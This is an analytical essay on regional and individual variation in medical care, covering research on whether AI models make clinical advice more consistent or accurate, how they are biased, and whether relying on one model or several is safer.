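In *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences* (2019), Cutler, Skinner and colleagues used surveys that asked patients what care they would want in hypothetical situations and doctors what they would recommend, then compared the answers with Medicare spending. Patients' preferences explained relatively little of the regional variation in spending, and doctors' beliefs about treatment were the most important factor. They estimated that doctors' beliefs unsupported by clinical evidence were associated with 12% of spending on all Medicare patients and 35% of spending on end-of-life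 care.

These results measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Finkelstein and colleagues divided up the differences between regions, while the 12% and 35% are shares of total spending. Patients can also account for almost half of the regional differences even if their preferences matter little, as long as most of their share comes from illness. A reasonable reading is that illness explains a large part of the variation, patients' wishes a small part, and doctors' beliefs a large part of what remains. The finding on preferences is the less certain of the two, because people's answers to a hypothetical question may not match what they want when they are ill.

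Both the place share and the patient share include some harmful and some harmless variation. The place share reflects local skill as well as doctors' habits and spare beds. The patient share includes regional differences in what patients demand, even when the treatment is useless. Parents in the 1930s, for example, sometimes asked for tonsillectomies.

Bronner and Goodman, who work on the Dartmouth Atlas, reply that researchers have repeatedly looked for hidden differences between patients and have failed to explain the variation away. They consider it proven "beyond any reasonable doubt" that unwarranted variation exists. The evidence supports this, since at least half of the regional differences remain after Finkelstein and colleagues adjust for differences between patients. It does not support the stronger idea that patients' needs hardly matter.

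Regional averages also miss much of the disagreement between individual doctors. If half the doctors in every town recommended surgery for a condition and half advised against it, all the towns would have the same surgery rate and a map would show no variation. Researchers have found unwarranted variation among doctors of similar expertise as well as among hospitals and regions, according to *Attributing practice variation by its sources*. The study of New York schoolchildren is therefore better evidence than the Atlas of whether a different doctor would have given a patient different advice.

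The critics' last point is that medicine is often uncertain. If nobody knows which of two treatments is better, two doctors can disagree without either making an avoidable mistake. Wennberg and Gittelsohn also took the differences in Vermont as a sign of uncertainty about what worked. But uncertainty weakens the argument for uniform advice. Suppose one of two treatments is better, nobody knows which, and doctors are evenly split. Half the patients get the worse treatment. If one adviser picks a treatment for everyone, the expected number who get the worse one is the same, but either everyone gets it or no one does. Uniform advice improves on disagreement only if the adviser has better evidence or makes better use of it. Uniform advice could also make it harder to discover which treatment is better, because doctors would no longer have two groups of patients to compare.

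### How much harm does the variation do?

Some of the harm comes from patients not getting care they should have received. In 2003 Elizabeth McGlynn and colleagues checked a sample of US medical records against 439 measures of quality, most of them concerned with underuse. Wennberg reports that patients received the recommended care less than 55% of the time. This is still the best-known figure of its kind, but it is more than twenty years old and does not show how often patients miss recommended care now. The missed care also includes care that patients declined or could not get, so the figure does not measure how many doctors gave wrong advice.

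Too much care can also do harm. Wennberg describes a study in which researchers followed patients for up to five years after a hip fracture, a heart attack or surgery for colon cancer. People with these conditions generally need hospital treatment wherever they live, which makes the conditions useful for comparing regions. Death rates were higher in regions that treated patients more intensively. Bronner and Goodman suggest that extra care could harm people because doctors with more capacity may label more people as ill, treat conditions that would never have caused trouble, and expose patients to more chances of a mistake.

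A comparison of regions cannot prove that the extra care caused the extra deaths, because regions with high spending may differ in other ways that affect survival. The Atlas's comparisons of hospitals are also limited because they cover only patients who died. This helps to ensure that everyone in the comparison was seriously ill, but it leaves out anyone whom intensive treatment saved. The evidence that high-spending regions gained little from their extra spending is therefore stronger than the evidence that the extra care caused deaths.

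The same region often provided too much of one kind of care and too little of another. In the first Atlas, many of the regions that used the most supply-sensitive care had low rates of effective care. Wennberg suggests that patients in high-spending regions see so many doctors that it becomes unclear who is responsible for making sure they get what they need.

Removing variation would not by itself remove this harm, because the benefit of consistent advice depends on how good the advice is. In Manhattan, 64% of Medicare patients with diabetes had the recommended eye examination. If every region had matched that rate, regional variation would have disappeared, but 36% of patients would still have missed the examination.

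### What guidelines and older tools changed

Tonsillectomy is a good test of whether guidelines make care more consistent, because researchers have long measured how much its use varies and the criteria for surgery have become much more precise. In 1984 US researchers set out the Paradise criteria, which recommend surgery for children who have had, for example, at least seven episodes of tonsillitis in the past year. Later trials found no major benefit from operating on children with milder disease, and national guidelines became stricter.

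Van Munster and colleagues reviewed 21 studies from 12 countries and found no evidence that these changes had reduced variation, although they had expected a reduction. Some of the ratios from their review appear below, with a figure for Australia from *Sociodemographic associations of geographic variation in paediatric tonsillectomy and adenoidectomy*.

| Place | Period | Highest area's rate compared with the lowest |
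|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 1932–1936 | about 13 times |
| Manitoba, Canada | 1972–1974 | about 13 times |
| Scotland | 1990 | about 2 times |
| England | 2005–2010 | about 7 times |
| Australia | 2015 report | 6.5 times |

The table does not show a clear trend, because the studies used areas of different sizes. Small areas tend to vary more, partly by chance. The ratio of the highest rate to the lowest also exaggerates the typical difference between areas. In a 2012 atlas of English healthcare, that ratio was about six, but it fell to 2.9 after the researchers excluded the highest and lowest rates.

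Ratios also don't show how much rarer tonsillectomy has become. In the late 1930s, the share of schoolchildren who had the operation ranged from 0.1% to 5.0% across English districts. In the 2012 atlas, the range for children under 18 was about 0.08% to 0.5%. The gap between the extremes shrank from nearly five percentage points to less than half a point, so far fewer children now have the operation only because of where they live. Antibiotics and the decline of the theory that infected tonsils spread disease through the body contributed to this change, and stricter guidelines may have too.

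Doctors can disagree even when criteria are precise, partly because they have to judge whether a patient meets them. Bacterial and viral tonsillitis have similar symptoms, so two doctors can count different numbers of episodes in the same child. Official guidelines also set different thresholds. The Danish guideline treats the Paradise criteria as the minimum for surgery in children with recurrent tonsillitis, while the Dutch one allows doctors to consider surgery after four to six episodes in a year.

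Research on children's ear infections suggests that care depends partly on factors that no guideline covers. *Considering the full care pathway in regional variation in paediatric otitis media* reports that family doctors' referrals to specialists in Norway depended on the doctors' workload and on how easily patients could reach a hospital. In Canada, rates of ear surgery differed almost tenfold between small areas and were higher where the referring doctors were more enthusiastic about surgery.

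Programmes that did more than publish advice have had better results. Wennberg reports that organised medical groups such as Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, followed guidelines more closely than independent practices once the groups had set up ways to identify and follow up patients who needed care. In 1990 and 1991, heart surgeons in one study group shared data on their patients' outcomes, trained in quality improvement and visited each other's hospitals. Deaths after bypass surgery fell by 24%, according to Managed Care's *9 Ways To Reduce Unwarranted Variation*, which draws on data from 15,095 patients. Heart surgery may have been improving anyway, so the programme might not account for the whole reduction. The surgeons also started with a record of how their own patients had fared, which a written guideline does not provide.

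Checklists and older decision software, such as automatic reminders in a patient's electronic record, work best for effective care, where the right action is the same for nearly everyone and the record shows whether it has happened. For example, they can keep a doctor from forgetting an overdue eye examination. They are much less useful when the doctor has to weigh vague symptoms or a patient's wishes. An AI model can discuss those with the patient, but if it applied the Paradise criteria, it would still depend on someone's uncertain count of a child's sore throats.

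## Does an AI model make advice more consistent and more accurate?

Each doctor judges how guidelines apply, whereas people who use one AI model get that judgement from a single source. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026) tested whether this reduces variation by giving seven models a preventive care survey that 137 primary care doctors had answered in 2017.

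The survey described a 50-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man, both smokers with obesity, high blood pressure and high cholesterol. For each patient, the doctors rated about a dozen recommended services, such as advice on diet, from 1 (definitely do not discuss) to 5 (definitely discuss). They did this once for a 40-minute visit and once for a visit with only five minutes for prevention. Avnat and colleagues had every model answer as 137 imaginary doctors whose ages, sexes and experience resembled those of the real doctors. They told each model to apply the guidelines of May 2017.

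The models' ratings varied much less than the doctors'. The models' median standard deviation was 0.40 to 0.55 points, depending on the patient and the visit, compared with 0.77 to 1.39 points for the doctors. The difference was largest in the short visits, when doctors had to leave out most of the services and disagreed about which ones.

Avnat and colleagues then separated the services on which doctors largely agreed from those on which they were divided. The models matched doctors in 94% of comparisons where at least 75% of doctors, or at most 25%, would have prioritised the service, but in only 21% where doctors were divided. Some of this mismatch is due to the models' consistency, since a model that gives nearly the same answer every time cannot reproduce an even split.

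But in the short visits, only 8.8% of the models' imaginary doctors gave a high priority to diet, exercise and weight on the services where opinion was divided, compared with 38% of real doctors. The original survey had already found that doctors gave lifestyle advice too little attention, considering how much it could help these patients. The models were more consistent than the doctors, but they exaggerated this bias. In a short visit, a patient would have been much less likely to hear about exercise from a typical model than from a randomly chosen doctor, and asking the model again would have made little difference.

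Overall, the models' choices were no worse than the doctors'. For the woman's long visit, one model's choices had a higher expected gain in years of life per service than the doctors' choices. The same was true of four models in each of the other three situations, partly because they chose fewer services.

All seven models date from 2025, and five were "mini" or "flash" versions, built to be fast and cheap. Larger, newer models might give lifestyle advice more weight. But the models that reasoned step by step before answering followed the doctors' rankings more closely than the others did, so better reasoning may not remove habits that a model has learned from doctors.

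### Asking the same question again

A model can also give conflicting answers to the same question. Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, put four hospital dilemmas to OpenEvidence and five general chatbots. One was whether to transfuse a man with heart failure whose blood count had fallen just below the usual threshold. Another was whether a woman who normally took a blood thinner to prevent strokes should restart it before going home after treatment for a bleeding ulcer. Guidelines give limited direction in such cases, and doctors disagree about what to do. Each tool answered each case five times, each time in a new session.

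In half of the 24 combinations of tool and case, the tool gave the same recommendation all five times. In six others it split three to two, the most even split possible with five yes-or-no answers. The tools' most common answers also differed, splitting three to three on whether to restart the blood thinner and on whether to discharge a man with a slightly worse kidney test.

Based on the published tallies, two people who put the same case to the same tool would have received opposite recommendations about 25% of the time, compared with about 47% if they had used two different tools. Sharing a tool would therefore have roughly halved the disagreement in these cases.

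OpenEvidence was the only tool that never changed its recommendation. Its answers were also the most concise and confident, and in the ulcer case only OpenEvidence omitted the patient's risk of stroke. No tool mentioned that the cases were inherently uncertain.

More recent models seem more consistent. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 cases in which both options were medically reasonable but served different values, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will. They asked each of 12 leading models about every case ten times and compared the results with the choices of 25 doctors. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. The doctors were divided on 24 of the 50 cases, with neither option getting more than 70% support. The models were about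 as consistent on those cases as on the rest.

The cases may explain part of the difference from Landon and colleagues' results. Landon and colleagues used cases a few lines long, as a busy doctor might type them, that left out details that could have determined the answer. Chandak and colleagues wrote fuller descriptions, stated what the patient wanted and offered exactly two options.

These 50 cases have no single right answer, so consistent advice on them is not a sign of accuracy. It means that one set of priorities decides every case. Most of the models had priorities within the range that Chandak and colleagues found among individual doctors, so a patient could have met a doctor who shared those priorities or one who did not. Chandak and colleagues warn that a single model "would amplify its particular values to patients at scale". In the breast cancer example, this would be like every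 doctor recommending lumpectomy.

### Consistent answers that ignore the patient

A model can be extremely consistent because its answers depend little on the case, and it would then score well in a study that measured only agreement. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 models with 60 practitioners on 60 real outpatient cases. One specialised model, BianCang, gave 42 of the 60 patients the same diagnosis, including one with kidney disease and one whose breast cancer had spread. Another, HuatuoGPT-2, prescribed the same herbal mixture in 32 cases.

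Even the better models disagreed on some things. As a group, the models agreed with one another more than the practitioners did on which herbs to prescribe and on the syndrome, the pattern of symptoms that guides treatment in Chinese medicine. But the practitioners agreed more on diagnoses and on how patients should take the medicine. Whether AI reduces variation can therefore depend on the part of the consultation being measured.

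Five senior practitioners scored the reports without knowing who had written them. They preferred DeepSeek-R1's reports to the human practitioners' reports in 58 of the 60 cases. However, most of the leading general models prescribed more ingredients and higher total doses than the human practitioners did. The scores reflect what experts in this tradition approve of and don't show whether the prescriptions would have helped the patients.

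### Asking in different words

Repeating a question word for word is an easy test of consistency, because two patients with the same illness rarely describe it the same way. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, rewrote medical cases to make the patient sound more emotional or less certain while trying to keep the medical facts the same. Five models and ten doctors then decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral.

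On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the doctors 90.5%, measured against the majority view of three doctors. When the patient used more colourful language, accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points for GPT-4o and about 16 for Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller open model.

GPT-4o, one of the five models tested, also did the rewriting and might have accidentally changed some medical facts. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the doctors' majority recommendation stayed the same. Averaged over all types of rewriting, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points, Qwen2.5-32B lost 13 and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2, while the doctors gained 0.8. This comparison favours the doctors because it leaves out the cases where new wording changed their majority view. Still, the losses show that the models changed many recommendations that the doctors did not. These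 are older models, and GPT-4o was much steadier than the weakest of them, so the losses could be smaller today.

Most of the models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did, and rewriting often made this worse. If many people used the same model, such a bias could send many extra people to the same clinics.

### Differences by sex, race and income

A model's answer depends on all the text it receives, so a patient's sex, race or income can change the advice even when it is medically irrelevant. Researchers can test for this by changing only that detail. Gourabathina and colleagues did so for gender, after removing cases that contained gender-specific medical information. Swapping or deleting words that showed the patient's gender affected the models' recommendations more than the doctors'. DeepSeek-R1-32B lost more than 12 points of accuracy under every type of rewriting,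 including these two. Changes in tone affected GPT-4o and several other models more than changes in gender did.

Leaving a patient's race out of the question may not prevent a model's advice from varying by race. Gourabathina and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Hammaad Adam and colleagues, which reported that doctors' notes differ detectably by patients' race and that these differences lead models to different recommendations. Avnat and colleagues cite earlier studies that found inequities in AI-assisted care linked to patients' demographics and resources. Income could affect advice in the same way. If poorer patients in the training data received fewer scans, a model might learn to suggest fewer scans to someone who mentions losing their job.

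Doctors have such biases too, but not all to the same degree, so a patient might escape one by seeing another doctor. A bias in a shared model would affect everyone in the group who used it. A study of consistency could also miss the bias, because the model might treat poor patients differently from rich ones but be consistent within each group.

### How accurate are the answers?

In June 2026, a team at NYU Langone Health in New York published a comparison in *Nature Medicine* of general chatbots with two tools made for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Dennstädt reports in *Medicine*, an article for the German technology site heise online, that the general chatbots did better on all three tests. The first test used 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The second used 500 tasks from HealthBench, which scores answers against criteria written by doctors.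 The third used 100 questions that doctors at NYU Langone had typed into the hospital's own version of GPT, and 12 doctors scored the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which tool had produced them.

| Tool | Exam questions correct | HealthBench (out of 100) | Doctors' own questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
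| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

Google's AI Overview, the feature that gave the wrong liver values, scored 3.27 on the doctors' own questions, about the same as the two clinical tools. UpToDate's tool declined to answer 19% of those questions. The doctors' safety scores for the tools did not differ significantly.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) soon found the opposite in a second study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They took 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, a set they call Real-POCQi, and recruited 149 doctors to compare pairs of answers in their own specialties, again without knowing which tool had written them. OpenEvidence came first on accuracy, usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. On accuracy, the doctors preferred it to GPT-5.5 in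 45.0% of comparisons and preferred GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, which leaves about 40% as ties.

Researchers at universities and hospitals, including the University of California, San Francisco, and Harvard, wrote the second study, and none is affiliated with OpenEvidence. But the company helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the doctors who took part. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and only 1.2% of them completed the evaluation. Doctors without an OpenEvidence account also rated its answers as the most accurate, though by a smaller margin than account holders did, so loyalty is unlikely to explain the whole result.

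The two studies probably conflict in part because each drew its questions from users of one of the competing products, and doctors may ask a general chatbot and a literature tool different kinds of question. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, says in Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026) that he uses OpenEvidence to look up details such as a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. The studies also tested different versions of GPT and Claude. The NYU doctors scored each answer separately, while Feng and colleagues' doctors chose between two answers and mostly worked in the specialty the question came from.

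Another problem with the first two NYU tests is that a panel of three AI models scored them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models rank one another's answers to the Real-POCQi questions, with the names hidden. All eight favoured their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher, out of eight, than the other models did. A panel of general models could therefore have given general models an advantage. This bias cannot explain the third NYU test, in which doctors gave the scores and the general models still won.

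OpenEvidence has called on *Nature Medicine* to retract the NYU paper, alleging flawed methods and an undisclosed conflict of interest. According to Spichak, the company claims the NYU team asked for access to its software to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. The team stands by its results and says it disclosed its relevant interests.

Neither set of doctors' ratings shows how often a tool gives advice that would harm a patient. A tool can win most comparisons by giving slightly more complete answers, even if both tools are right or both are wrong. Doctors in Feng and colleagues' study took a median of about two minutes to rate a pair of answers on all five qualities, which is hardly enough time to check the sources. For people who all rely on one tool, it matters more how often the tool is seriously wrong and how many of them receive the same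 wrong answer.

### When clinicians use the tools

Doctors usually perform better on written cases when they have AI help. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Better Together* (2025) reports that in a randomized trial of 92 doctors and five hypothetical patients, doctors who used a chatbot made better decisions about tests and treatment than those with only conventional resources. *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) comes closest to testing practice variation. Doctors chose treatments for liver cancer with and without a specialised model, and their choices differed less when they used it. Junior doctors who used the model were at least as accurate as more experienced colleagues on the same cases. All of these doctors were reading prepared cases, not treating patients.

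AI help can also lead doctors who had the right answer to make the same mistake. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions, then saw an AI tool's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

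When the tool was wrong and the doctor had been right, the doctor gave up the correct answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought at least one source supported the tool's answer. If no source seemed to support it, they did so in only 2 of 25. The numbers are small, and the mistakes that seemed to have support may have been more plausible in other ways. But a shared tool can show the same wrong answer and convincing source to every doctor who asks. The doctors' errors would then become more correlated even as their average accuracy improved.

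The best evidence from actual care comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care, use a tool there called AI Consult that reads their notes and warns of possible mistakes. An early study by Penda and OpenAI, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), covered 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

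Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested the tool's effect on patients in a randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed more than 9,000 of their patients for two weeks. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The result is therefore compatible with a modest benefit or none. Expert reviewers found that officers with the tool recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. Prescribing of antibiotics and malaria drugs did not differ significantly between the groups.

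The two Penda studies are compatible. About 98% of patients in each group of the trial did well, and many had infections that may have cleared up whatever the clinician did. A tool could therefore prevent many mistakes in such clinics and still have little effect on how patients fare over two weeks.

The trial also showed that clinicians often did not fully follow the tool's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious warnings and rated 92% of them as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed the advice completely in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%. At that rate, even perfectly consistent advice would not have made care uniform. But if the advice had been wrong, some patients would have been protected because the officers did not always follow it.

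### When the public uses them

Members of the public have more trouble getting good advice from a model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and how urgently the patient needed care. Some people used one of three AI models, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

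When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, and people without a model had 1.76 times the users' odds of naming one. The models alone judged urgency correctly 56.3% of the time. Their users did so at most 44.2% of the time, and their accuracy was not significantly different from that of people without a model. Both groups of people tended to choose less urgent care than the patient needed (under-triage).

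The researchers traced part of the problem to what people typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations they read closely, the first message left out information that the model needed, though in seven of those the person mentioned more symptoms later. The models still brought up a relevant condition in about two-thirds or more of all conversations. But only about a third of the conditions they suggested were correct, and people had difficulty telling which ones.

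In the most extreme case, two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with AI models as the users. These simulated users scored higher than real people, and their results did not vary as real people's did. Avnat and colleagues' finding should therefore be treated with caution, because it also relied on simulated people and a fixed description of each patient. People with the same illness type different things, so a model that responds in nearly the same way to identical text may still give them different advice.

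Doctors deal with incomplete descriptions by asking questions. In a classic study cited by *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), doctors had already reached the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient. The same paper describes a test of ChatGPT Health in which the advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when relatives played down the symptoms. A doctor might hear the same remarks but can also examine the patient.

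Models can also ask questions, with mixed success. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models that had to request medical details one at a time. Models that obtained more of the available information were usually more accurate, with a correlation of 0.69. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall. The correlation does not prove that asking more questions would make the weaker models more accurate, because better models may be better at both asking and reasoning. Still, if a model asked every patient the same necessary questions, its advice would depend less on what each patient happened to mention.

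The models in Bean and colleagues' trial were already old when the results appeared in February 2026, and newer ones may handle incomplete messages better. Finding out would require another trial with real people, because neither exam scores nor simulated users predicted how people would do in this one.

### Variation in actual care

No study appears to have compared variation in actual care before and after doctors or patients began using an AI model. Researchers have mostly measured how models and doctors respond to fixed written cases. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) points out that the most impressive results come from such cases. A review cited by Xie and colleagues found 4,609 studies of language models in clinical medicine up to September 2025. Of these, 1,048 used data from real patients and only 19 were prospective randomized trials.

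Some of the necessary data may already exist. The Penda trial recorded how 52 clinical officers with the AI tool and 51 without it prescribed antibiotics. Agweyu and colleagues compared the two groups' averages, but the same records could show whether the officers with the tool also prescribed more like one another. Each officer would need to have seen similar patients, and enough of them that the differences between officers were not mostly chance. In the United States, researchers could combine insurance claims with the dates when doctors started using OpenEvidence. The results would be harder to interpret because recent graduates use the tool more than older doctors and may have practised differently anyway.

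Researchers would also have to record whether care improved or worsened. Suppose 38% of doctors in a town discuss exercise during short visits, and then all of them adopt a model that leaves it out. Variation between the doctors would fall to zero, and no patient would hear about exercise.

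## Would several different models be safer than one?

If the doctors in that town used several different models, some of their patients might still hear about exercise. Researchers call it a *polyculture* when different people get advice from different models or advisers. An *ensemble* combines the outputs of several models into one answer, for example by majority vote. Either can protect patients only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

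Most of the theory comes from research on hiring, because many employers buy software from the same few companies to screen job applicants. Some of its conclusions also apply to health advice, but others depend on each job going to only one person.

### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan analysed a market in which two firms hire one person each. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluators or with an algorithm available to both firms. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while their evaluators make independent mistakes. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list who is still available.

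Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. The human evaluators put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. (Both follow the Mallows model, a standard model in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order.) The average value of the person a firm hires is then:

| The firm uses | The other firm uses | Average value of the firm's hire |
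|---|---|---|
| Own evaluators | Own evaluators | 1.241 |
| Algorithm | Own evaluators | 1.282 |
| Own evaluators | Algorithm | 1.227 |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 1.239 |

If the other firm uses its own evaluators, adopting the algorithm raises the quality of a firm's hires from 1.241 to 1.282. If the other firm has already adopted the algorithm, adopting it too raises the quality from 1.227 to 1.239. Both firms therefore adopt it, and both end up with slightly worse hires than if neither had (1.239 instead of 1.241).

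The loss comes from the firm that hires second. If it uses the same ranking as its competitor, it has to take that ranking's second choice. If it makes its own ranking, it will sometimes disagree about who is best and can then hire its own first choice, who is better on average than a second choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee filling two posts. Under their conditions, the committee should hire its favourite, then rank the remaining candidates afresh the next day instead of hiring the original runner-up.

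The effect is usually small. The firms in the example lose about 0.2%, and in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples the loss is about 4%. The effect also occurs only when the algorithm is slightly better than the humans. If the algorithm in the example put the best candidate first 61% of the time, both firms would do better by sharing it. The result also depends on how rankings go wrong. Under Plackett-Luce, another standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm does no harm.

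### Many employers and the same applicants

Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, extended the analysis to markets with many firms and applicants. Each applicant has a true value, but firms see only a score that contains random error. In a monoculture, every firm sees the same score, while in a polyculture, each firm gives the applicant its own score with independent error. A firm makes an offer to everyone who scores above a cutoff, which settles at the level that fills all the jobs.

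An applicant in a polyculture needs only one score above the cutoff. With many firms, it is very unlikely that every firm will underrate a strong applicant, so almost all the jobs go to the best applicants, even if each firm's scores are quite inaccurate. This requires very large scoring errors to be rare, as they are in a bell curve. In a monoculture, a strong applicant with one unlucky score gets no offers. But applicants who get offers get them from every firm, so they can all take the job they like best. The number of people hired is the same in both cases.

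Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that a shared algorithm is unfair to the people it rejects, because it can shut them out of a whole field of work for an arbitrary reason. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues develop this argument in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). Recruiters, like doctors, differ in how biased they are. In a study they cite, 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in decisions about whom to interview. Applicants therefore had some chance of reaching a less biased firm, and a shared algorithm could remove that chance.

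### The defence of monoculture

Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, and Brian Hedden have since argued that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. In response to the exclusion argument, they say that rejection by one firm does not lead to rejection by all, even when every firm uses the same ranking. Once the first firm has hired its favourite, the runner-up is at the top of the list for the next firm. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be unemployed whichever algorithms the firms use. A polyculture can also leave out someone whom every firm rates highly. If every firm ranks the same person second and each has a different favourite, that person gets no job.

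They also point out that both theoretical models assume that errors in the firms' separate evaluations are independent. Real recruiters share biases, such as overrating attractive people, and hiring algorithms often learn from overlapping data. The advantage of polyculture shrinks as its members' errors become more correlated.

Their other main argument is that a single algorithm can be an ensemble. To test this, they simulated 1,000 candidates whose true values followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Every score was the candidate's true value plus an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the ordinary monoculture, all the firms used the same score for each candidate. In the polyculture, each firm used its own independent score. In the ensemble monoculture, all the firms used the average of the polyculture's scores. Firms hired the best candidates in the ensemble monoculture,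 slightly worse ones in the polyculture, and the worst in the ordinary monoculture. This order held for every number of firms they tried, whether the firms hired in turn or all at once.

The ensemble won because it used all the available information in every decision, while each firm in the polyculture used only its own score. Averaging 25 independent scores cuts the standard deviation of the error from 0.5 to 0.1. If the errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging would cut it only to 0.36, and adding more scores could not bring it below 0.35. The simulation therefore shows how well an ensemble can do when its members are independent, which is the most favourable case for both the ensemble and the polyculture.

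Hedden and Raghavan doubt that employers could build such an ensemble in practice, because someone would have to collect every hiring manager's opinion. They give more weight to the objection that a shared algorithm tries too few unproven options.

### What carries over to health advice

The reply about the fixed number of jobs does not apply to most health advice, because any number of people can receive correct advice. Using the same adviser can therefore change how many people are harmed, as well as which people.

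Hedden and Raghavan accept that their reply works only when places are limited. They agree that with film awards, where every ceremony can choose the same actor, a shared ranking would leave more actors without an award. They leave medicine to future work, so applying this point to health advice is an inference from their argument, not their own conclusion.

Competition would probably reduce uniformity in film awards, because nobody would watch a ceremony whose result they already knew. It gives AI companies less reason to differ on health advice. If a company's rivals already recommend the correct drug dose, it gains nothing by recommending a different one. It could gain by catching illnesses that its rivals miss, but only if patients find out which model was right, and many never will.

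Kleinberg and Raghavan's result also mostly does not apply to health advice, but here the difference favours a shared model. Their firms lose because they compete for the same person, whereas two patients can take the same medicine. When a medicine is plentiful and each patient follows only the adviser's first recommendation, patients do best on average if they all use the most accurate model. A problem like the hiring committee's arises when a treatment fails and the patient needs another. The model's second choice comes from the same ranking that put the failed treatment first, so an independent adviser's recommendation could be more useful.

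Peng and Garg's result supports asking several advisers about a serious illness, but it also relies on firms in a job market raising their cutoffs when many applicants score well, so that they don't hire too many people. Medical advisers don't become stricter when a patient consults several of them. Suppose each of five independent advisers misses a disease in 10% of people who have it and wrongly suspects it in 10% of people who don't. At least one of the five will almost certainly detect the disease in a patient who has it, but at least one will also wrongly suspect it in 41% of people who don't.

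Of the arguments about hiring, the case for combining several opinions applies best to health advice, because combining opinions can help whether or not places are limited. AI models are also easier to combine than hiring managers, since a program can send the same question to several models within seconds. Whether this improves the advice depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

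The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 400 models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if the models had chosen among them at random. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

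Models were more likely to share wrong answers if they came from the same company, had the same underlying design or were similar in size. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company added about 7 percentage points to the agreement rate, and sharing a design added about 8. More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer in more than 99% of the cases where both were wrong. A patient who uses the two most accurate models to get a second opinion may therefore be relying on two whose remaining errors are especially similar.

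The questions covered many academic subjects, and the models are now old, but 2026 studies of medical questions found similar patterns. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested 12 models from six developers on 3,076 medical questions. All 12 missed the same 107 questions, and on 94 of those at least eight models chose the same wrong answer. If the models' errors had been independent, the chance of all 12 missing a given question would have been less than one in a billion, based on their accuracies.

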